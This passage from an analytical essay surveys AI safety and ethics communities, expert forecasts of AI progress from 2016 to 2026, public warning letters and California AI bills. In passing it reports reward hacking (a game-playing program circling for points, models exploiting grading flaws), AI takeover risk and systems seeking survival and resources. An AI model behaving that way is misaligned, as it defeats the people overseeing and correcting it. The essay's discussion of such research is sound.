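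Belfield found all five broadly favourable. In 2013, AI researchers helped put lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets without a human decision, on the agenda of a UN arms control forum. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers later signed a letter against such weapons. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse military images, and the company decided not to renew it.

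But Belfield simply asserted that AI researchers had strong shared causal beliefs and tests of validity. The second half of his paper also suggests a different explanation for their success. Skilled researchers were so scarce that some with little experience earned $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and companies could not easily replace them. Google may have given up Maven because it feared losing engineers, whatever it thought of their arguments. If so, researchers' influence should weaken as more people learn their skills. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, which fits this explanation, although competition for military contracts could also explain it.

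The legal scholar Matthijs Maas was more cautious about whether AI researchers were united enough to influence arms control. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew three lessons from nuclear weapons. Shared norms can slow the spread of a weapon, organised experts can help bring about agreements to control it, and complex systems whose parts interact quickly will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. A promise to keep a human in control may therefore not prevent accidents. The nuclear comparison has limits, because nuclear arms controllers could offer governments a theory of stable deterrence. The campaign against autonomous weapons had a strong moral argument but no comparable theory to offer a general who thought such weapons would make war less likely.

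### What machine learning researchers thought in 2019

Neither activists nor institutes can speak for everyone who builds AI. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. The survey went to 3,030 researchers in autumn 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) replied.

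Of those who replied, 68 per cent wanted AI safety to have higher priority, up from 47 per cent in a similar survey in 2016. Fifty-nine per cent thought institutions should discuss the ethical implications of risky work before publishing it. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on autonomous weapons, and 31 per cent said they would resign or threaten to if their employer took up such work. Only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics.

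The finding on safety is easy to overinterpret. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, so a researcher could want more of it without expecting a catastrophe. The 2016 survey had used a different definition. Non-response also makes the level of agreement uncertain. If all 524 respondents answered the question, the share of the full 3,030 who agreed could in principle be anything from 12 to 94 per cent, depending on the views of those who did not reply. The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme, since respondents differed only modestly from the rest on the measures Zhang and colleagues could check, such as citation counts.

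The respondents gave high priority to problems that the two communities treated separately. Bias in criminal justice, failures of critical AI systems and mass surveillance were all among the five problems they most wanted companies and governments to manage carefully over the next ten years. Their trust in institutions also differed from the American public's. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the US military at 0.73 on average, compared with 1.56 among the public. A government that relied on these researchers for advice on military AI would get advice shaped by their political views as well as their expertise.

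### Haas's four criteria

The entries below are judgements about the period up to 2022.

| Criterion | Safety community | Ethics community | Machine learning researchers as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Mostly met: members want to prevent catastrophe, though not all are longtermists | Mostly met: members want fair treatment and accountability to the people affected | Partly met: most oppose autonomous weapons, but they differ on other military work |
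| Shared causal beliefs | Not met: members disagree about how advanced AI would cause a disaster | Partly met: members agree that unequal societies produce biased systems, but not on whether better software would help | Not met: no common account of AI's effects on society |
| Shared tests of validity | Not met for claims about future systems | Partly met: audits can measure errors, but definitions of fairness conflict | Partly met: benchmarks measure performance, not social effects |
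| Common policy aim | Partly met: more safety research, but no agreement on slowing AI down | Partly met: more accountability, but some want audits and others bans | Partly met: a majority favours review before publication |

Both communities best fit Haas's definition in their shared values, but any campaign has shared values. The safety community is less united in its causal beliefs. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with specialists, found more disagreement on important questions than an outsider might expect. Many thought the main danger was an AI system seizing power in pursuit of the wrong goals, but others worried more about people misusing AI or about society adapting badly. These concerns lead to different policies. For example, publishing a model's inner workings might help researchers find its hidden goals, but it might also help a terrorist remove its safeguards.

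The ethics community had more evidence but a similar difficulty with remedies. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their results, the companies they named made their facial analysis programs considerably more accurate on darker-skinned women. Some critics regarded this as progress, but others thought more accurate facial recognition would only make it easier for the police to watch the same people.

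The lack of an agreed test is the more serious failure, because a group needs a test to find out that it is wrong. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. Nobody disputes the result, but Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask whether such failures are small-scale examples of what a more powerful system might do, or whether that extrapolation is unwarranted. Before 2022 neither side could name an experiment that would have changed the other's mind. The ozone scientists had also extrapolated, but they could predict what an aircraft would find over Antarctica if they were right.

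Some researchers have tried to supply the missing standards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that a close-knit field can become a monoculture, and proposes a code requiring authors to share their materials publicly and disclose attempts to break their own results. Such a code would make mistakes easier to find, but it would not settle how much an experiment on today's systems reveals about much more capable ones.

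Even the boundaries of AI safety are in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, discuss the simple view that any project to prevent or reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. On that view, people who audit court software are safety experts, and a government seeking a consensus of safety experts would have to consult them. In practice, many safety organisations define the field by catastrophic risk, which excludes many of the people most likely to disagree.

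### Agreeing on policy without agreeing on reasons

Stix and Maas thought the two communities could cooperate without settling their disagreements. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law, where judges or legislators often accept a rule while disagreeing about why it is right. Such an agreement makes sense when a dispute looks hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent. They suggested four areas for it: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, limits on military AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and rules against systems that manipulate people's opinions and behaviour. One researcher might support publication norms to protect vulnerable people from fraud, while another might support them to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

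They worried that officials would treat divided experts as competing interest groups. They cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. As a model, they cited the expert community behind the ABM Treaty, which they credited with a high level of consensus. This overstates how far those experts agreed, since they split over Safeguard, but the case still supports the argument because they influenced policy anyway.

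The proposal has a further advantage that Stix and Maas do not stress. If two groups with different assumptions separately conclude that a policy is sound, its soundness probably does not depend on either set of assumptions being true. Robust decision making is meant to find such policies. The advantage is smaller if the groups reach the policy by bargaining, because each may have accepted something it thinks mistaken in return for support elsewhere.

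Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement avoiding the underlying dispute may break down as soon as AI changes, and may cut short a debate that would have led to a better policy. It may also settle on phrases such as "responsible AI development" that commit nobody to anything. The Asilomar principles of 2017 had much the same weakness.

The two communities never reached a general agreement of this kind, and they still mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of co-authorship links joined researchers in the same category, and that 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the communities. They describe a continuing dispute over priorities. Critics of the safety community say that speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI is harming now. Critics of the ethics community reply that its calls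 for justice are often too vague for engineers to act on.

The 83 per cent figure may overstate the separation. Among authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51 per cent had used terms from both fields. People can also support the same law without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that both groups worried about opaque systems, results that others cannot reproduce and weak governance. Their sample left out the blog posts in which safety researchers make many of their arguments. They recommend joint work on the shared problems, which is close to what Stix and Maas had suggested.

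The European Union's AI Act, which legislators passed in 2024, came closest to the agreement that Stix and Maas wanted. It restricts police use of facial recognition in public places and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Someone from either community could support the whole law because part of it addressed their concerns.

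## What AI experts forecast and what happened, 2016 to 2026

People from the safety and ethics communities could support the AI Act without agreeing on how fast AI would advance. Officials who must decide how soon to act need some estimate of that pace, and researchers have repeatedly surveyed experts to get one. Enough time has passed to check some of the forecasts experts have made since 2016.

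### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in California, have run the largest surveys. In 2016 they heard from 352 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023 they added four venues and heard from 2,778 people, about 15 per cent of those they reached.

Their main question was when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, which probably explains most of the 13-year jump, though the wider choice of venues may have contributed. This explanation is not reassuring, because much of the evidence was available to the 2022 respondents before a popular product drew attention to it. OpenAI had published GPT-3, an earlier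 model of the same kind, in 2020.

The date moved even further when Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the 2023 respondents put the date for occupations at 2116, 69 years after the date for tasks. A minister could accurately quote either date from the same survey.

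Question wording also affected answers about extinction. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents, asked only about such outcomes caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, gave a median of 10 per cent. One cause of a disaster cannot be more likely than all its causes together, so these figures should not be read as measurements. They do suggest that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously, although people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply.

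### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that works with Philip Tetlock, tried to get more considered answers. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) for 169 superforecasters and experts. The participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and each team wrote up its arguments. The institute rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good written reasons (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for distant questions the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages participants to make an effort, but also to give conventional forecasts.

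The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. To count as advanced, an AI had to pass four tests, including learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Even these careful forecasters were inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year was 3.8 per cent by 2070 but 3 per cent by 2100, although the longer period includes the shorter one.

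By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute staff found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. Their largest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and experts in the field had given it 8.6 per cent. Google DeepMind's system reached that standard in July 2025, scoring 35 points out of 42.

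### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute began a monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. They weight the answers so that computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists each count for a quarter of the expert result. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. Some of the survey's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, which also funds much of the AI safety community, but the early results were not alarmist. Most of the panel expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did.

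The panel has since raised its expectations. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the second time how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, on a scale that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in 2022, but they now expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) slightly earlier than the experts did. The survey defined AGI as an affordable system that could outperform 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical work in their occupations.

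The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Their median date for AGI, 2050, was conditional on that happening, so the two answers together imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

A survey in May and June covered risks. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The next survey, in June and July, covered benefits. The median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly, and 85 if it progressed slowly. But forecasters expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in either case, according to the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

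### Errors in both directions

LEAP's short-term forecasts about AI's abilities have so far tended to be too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would score 33 per cent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* records that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that 33 per cent meant solving five of the 15 problems, and that the four best earlier models had solved three between them. The advance was therefore smaller than the score suggests, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert predicted.

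In the spring of 2026, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 per cent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

Many forecasts about AI have been too bold rather than too cautious. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, grades prominent public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had failed, and all four had predicted too much too soon. The table sets three of these failed predictions beside forecasts from the surveys.

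| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey: AI writes a good high-school essay by 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 | Too slow |
| 2016 survey: a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022 | No robot could | Too fast |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will soon outperform radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still train and need them | Too fast |
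| 2022 tournament: a 2.3% or 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | AI reached gold standard in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | AI Forecast Ledger counts this as missed | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within months | AI Forecast Ledger counts this as missed | Too fast |
| LEAP, 2025: 33% on hard programming problems by the end of 2030 | GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey | Too slow |

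These examples suggest that experts have underestimated progress in mathematics, writing and programming, where developers can test a model cheaply and often. They more often overestimated progress in physical work and how soon AI would replace people in real jobs. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few cases. The ledger also favours bold predictions because it records the most prominent ones. A list of prominent sceptical predictions would look different, and might include one by the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the great unsolved problems of mathematics.

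Robotaxis will be a better test, because the panel's forecast is on record and nobody yet knows the outcome. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. The share in late 2024 was 0.27 per cent, so it would have to triple every year to reach that level. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, assumed that it would double each year and forecast 2.2 per cent. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave more weight to manufacturing and city-by-city regulation.

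### The Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. When LEAP surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, only one had been solved, without AI. The experts' median forecast was a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, another by the end of 2027, rising to 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

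AI solved two of the Millennium Prize problems within 15 months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents, working for 88 hours, had settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. A computer then checked the proof in the programming language Lean (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's model. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof-checkers.

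The 10 per cent forecast may turn out to be a success under LEAP's rules, although it looks like a clear miss. The answer is "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. The institute will not consider a solution until at least two years after a suitable outlet has published it and mathematicians generally accept it. Even if a journal had published the Navier-Stokes proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have considered it before September 2028. Mayland had read these rules and therefore gave only 2 per cent for 2027, but 40 per cent for 2030.

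The rules leave some room for argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize money, but LEAP requires a report that a solution exists and does not require a prize to be awarded. A public statement from the Clay institute before the end of 2027 might therefore be enough. If people rather than AI get the credit, LEAP will ask five specialists whether the AI's part was original and important, and whether the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The specialists might disagree about Navier-Stokes, because OpenAI's paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced the result together, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), and because the proof relied heavily on a method that two Spanish mathematicians had developed.

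The forecasts for later dates are better evidence about what experts believed, because the two-year rule affects them less. An expert who gave 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040 would have reached an even chance in about 2038. Allowing two years for the rule, that implies a proof in about 2036, ten years later than it came. Nor was this only LEAP's view. In about November 2025, 230 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 38 per cent chance in answer to isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

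### What one missed forecast can show

LEAP scores its yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10 per cent scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

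The result for the Millennium forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the rules. If the answer for 2027 is "no", the experts score 0.01 and Mayland, who gave 2 per cent, scores 0.0004. If LEAP had asked only whether AI would find a proof, the same forecasts would have scored 0.81 and 0.96. Mayland would then have had the worst score, because he had read the rules most carefully and so gave the lowest probability.

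Even a genuine miss would prove little by itself. If a panel is right to say 10 per cent, the event should happen one time in ten. The panel's average score over many such questions will then be 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. The panel will do better than someone who always says 50 per cent as long as fewer than three in ten of the events happen.

One event carries some information. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the panel's 10 per cent forecasts come true 10 per cent of the time or 40 per cent of the time. After seeing one come true, the official should put the chance of the second possibility at 80 per cent. But that holds only if the official chose the forecast before knowing the result, and people now discuss the Millennium forecast because of what happened. The first three LEAP surveys included 18 questions, so some unlikely answers should turn out to be right.

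Several misses are stronger evidence than one. If ten independent events each have a 10 per cent chance, three or more of them will happen only about 7 per cent of the time. AI forecasts are not independent, though, because one advance in training can raise scores in both mathematics and programming. A proper test needs many resolved questions on different subjects. A study of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms found that forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas (EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026)). No comparable record exists for AI. The available evidence, especially the results of the 2022 tournament, supports the modest claim that since 2022 AI has usually passed a given test of ability sooner than expert panels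 expected.

### Extinction and the limits of debate

The 2022 tournament is best known for the disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about the risk of human extinction. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Their figures for the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period were about 2 and 12 per cent. The two groups were about equally accurate on the questions that have been resolved, so their records give little reason to prefer either group's view of extinction.

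The superforecasters and AI experts argued for months and barely moved towards each other. On a related question, the date of advanced AI, Hadshar's figures show that the spread of the superforecasters' estimates shrank by 38 per cent during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35 per cent. Only nine AI experts answered, so one or two of them could have caused the increase. Still, if both groups were learning the same facts from each other, we would not expect estimates to converge in one group and diverge in the other.

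Part of the explanation is that no event during the tournament could show anyone to be wrong. The two sides also had different starting points. Many sceptics began with how rarely anything kills a large share of humanity and wanted strong evidence before departing from that rate, while many worried participants began with what a system more capable than people might do and wanted a reason to think it would be safe. Either side could accept new facts about current models without changing its starting point.

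The institute tested this in a smaller project in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic at 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer, but even the best one was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. They disagreed much less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the worried group 40 per cent. Much of their dispute therefore seems to have been about how soon AI systems capable of this would arrive and how quickly society would adapt to them.

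In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field found another source of disagreement. The experts fell into two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried.

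Field suggests that explaining the concepts better would help. It might, but the survey cannot show that ignorance causes the lack of concern. People who already think a danger is real are more likely to read about it, and someone can reject an argument without knowing its technical name. The participants in the 2023 project knew the arguments well by the end and still disagreed. Field also found that 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is more common ground than the two clusters suggest. But people who put the risk at 0.5 per cent and at 50 per cent could both agree with that statement.

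### A mistake in LEAP's best-known question

The first LEAP survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. Under rapid progress, AI matches or surpasses the best people in most fields. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of what had happened, not how likely rapid progress was.

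*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, shows why the two questions have different answers. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20 per cent chance, and expects 90 per cent of the panel to say it happened if it does and 10 per cent to say so if it does not. The expected share is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26 per cent. Another expert who thinks the panel will choose at random among the three options should answer 33 per cent, whatever they believe about AI. Some respondents probably answered the simpler question by mistake, as one superforecaster has said he did, so nobody can now tell which question the 23 per cent figure reflects.

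The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its paper and *Introducing LEAP* to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who leads the project's research, defended the design. He argued that a direct question could not be scored because people in 2030 may disagree about how fast progress was, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on other evidence too. Both points are fair, but it seems better to do as titotal suggests and ask experts directly what they believe, then add a second question that can be scored.

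A critic also objected in a comment on the same post that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher. With no slower option, respondents may have taken it as the least that could happen. In the slow scenario, AI also rarely produces new solutions to difficult problems, which stopped being true of mathematics in 2026, four years early. None of the three scenarios fits well if AI is superb at mathematics while household robots are still clumsy.

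### What a government can use

An official who looks only at how a forecasting question was resolved can also miss important events that the question's rules exclude. In the risk survey, the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government imposed its June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These controls were the most important restriction of the year, but they did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

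Karger argues in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that publishing the views of experts and accurate forecasters side by side gives a debate a starting point, even if both groups are wrong. That is a reasonable aim, and the spread of answers is more useful for it than the median. On the Millennium question, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance by 2030, but a quarter of experts gave at least 50 per cent and another quarter gave 10 per cent or less.

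Their written reasons were even more useful. Those with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those with low forecasts often argued that current AI could apply known techniques but could not do creative mathematics. An official who read both arguments in 2025 would have known what to watch for and had grounds to change plans when the proofs arrived. Written reasons can also show when a forecast comes only from misreading the question.

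Forecasts that depend on a condition can be more useful than a single overall figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 2 per cent. In the risk survey, the median was 1 per cent if progress to 2030 was slow and 5 per cent if it was rapid. A government that would impose costly safeguards only if the chance were above 3 per cent would do nothing on the basis of the overall figure. With the two conditional figures, it would have reason to prepare the safeguards now, find out how fast AI is advancing, and impose them if progress is rapid.

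## Public warnings, industry influence and AI law, 2023 to 2026

The public, and probably most legislators, learned about AI experts' fears from open letters and speeches rather than surveys. Governments responded very differently to the four best-known warnings of these years.

### Four warnings

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2017 Asilomar principles, published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, signed it, as did Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others. Musk founded his own AI company that month. No laboratory paused, and no government ordered one to. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists,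 But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, judged that the letter had done nothing to slow AI. He saw the safety community's influence, however, in a Senate policy roadmap of May 2024, which was mostly about innovation but had a section on guarding against risks.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely, signed it along with Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In July seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. President Biden issued an executive order on AI on 30 October. Two days later, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed that the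 most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

The statement was one of several reasons for this activity. ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and officials were already meeting the heads of AI companies. Biden's deputy chief of staff told the Associated Press that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain, and that it had added to his concerns about AI.

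In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and eventually more than 100,000 others, but the company heads who had signed in 2023 did not. No government adopted the ban. Seven weeks after the call, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

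The 2025 statement would have given expert consensus a legal force it has rarely had, but did not define consensus or name anyone to judge whether it had been reached. The IPCC, which had temperature records to work with, took 33 years to call human influence on the climate "unequivocal". A ban on these terms might be permanent, which some signatories would presumably accept.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit flaws in the grading. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control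 it. Christiano had put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent in 2023, without giving a time frame, so he seems to have become more worried. By early December Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most capable models, but such bills take months to draft, so the lecture can hardly have caused them.

Governments took a good deal of action after the extinction statement, which called for nothing specific, but did nothing like the halts that the other two statements demanded. This seems to contradict the idea that experts need a workable remedy to be influential. A likely explanation is that the extinction statement left governments free to choose remedies that required little of them, such as voluntary commitments and a summit.

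### The experts who disagreed

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has called their fears of extinction preposterous. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence because they do not understand how the physical world works and cannot plan. He also argues that engineers will build safety into the systems that do reach that level. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is trying to build systems that learn how the world behaves, partly from video. He wants governments to regulate uses of AI but not AI research. He has also accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, are regulated out of existence.

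LeCun's technical view has a mixed record. The proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with his claim that language models are a dead end for reasoning. His claim about the physical world has held up better, since household robots are still clumsy. But a system would not need physical dexterity to break into a power company's computers, so even a correct account of what language models lack may not show that they are safe.

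In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and institutions. Adoption is the slowest of the three, particularly where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, as those of electricity did, which would give societies time to adapt. They think governments should aim for resilience, for example through better computer security and early detection of failures. They regard attempts to restrict who can build powerful AI as dangerous because such attempts concentrate power.

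Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is consistent with a year of startling AI results in mathematics, because they never claimed that progress in methods would be slow. In November 2025 they published a joint article with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI much stronger than today's, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology, and that nobody should yet trust AI with critical systems. They still disagree about whether such AI is near. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is probably weakest for AI research itself, because a developer can decide on its own to use its newest model to build the next one, while a hospital must satisfy regulators, doctors and insurers before it uses an AI system.

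Some researchers who study bias and labour object to the warnings themselves. The pause letter cited a paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four replied within days that talk of imaginary powerful minds distracted from companies exploiting workers and reproducing discrimination. Bender still holds this view and set it out in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

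Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which already concerned them more. The experiments measured public worry, but the critics are at least as concerned about research money and officials' time, which may be scarcer than public attention. The legislative record gives little support to the objection on those points. Biden's order covered discrimination in housing and hiring as well as dangerous models, and both parts ended when it was revoked.

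### California's two bills

California is the clearest case of expert advice on AI becoming law. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, whose sponsors included the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, keep the means to shut them down, and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

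Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. LeCun opposed it, as did Andrew Ng, another leading AI researcher, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose image dataset helped start the boom in neural networks. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it, while Anthropic concluded after winning amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. The legislature passed it by large majorities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost, when a small model used in a hospital or a power grid might be more dangerous than a large one that writes emails.

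Newsom then asked Li, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes to lead a working group on what the state should do. Rishi Bommasani, who had argued for evidence-based policy in *Science*, was one of the lead writers of the group's report. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and finished in June. The report recommended disclosure of safety practices, reporting of serious incidents, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. It took no position on any particular bill.

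Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. It initially included whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the working group reported, he added disclosure and incident reporting requirements. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Proposal | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Working group (June 2025) | SB 53 (law since January 2026) |
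|---|---|---|---|
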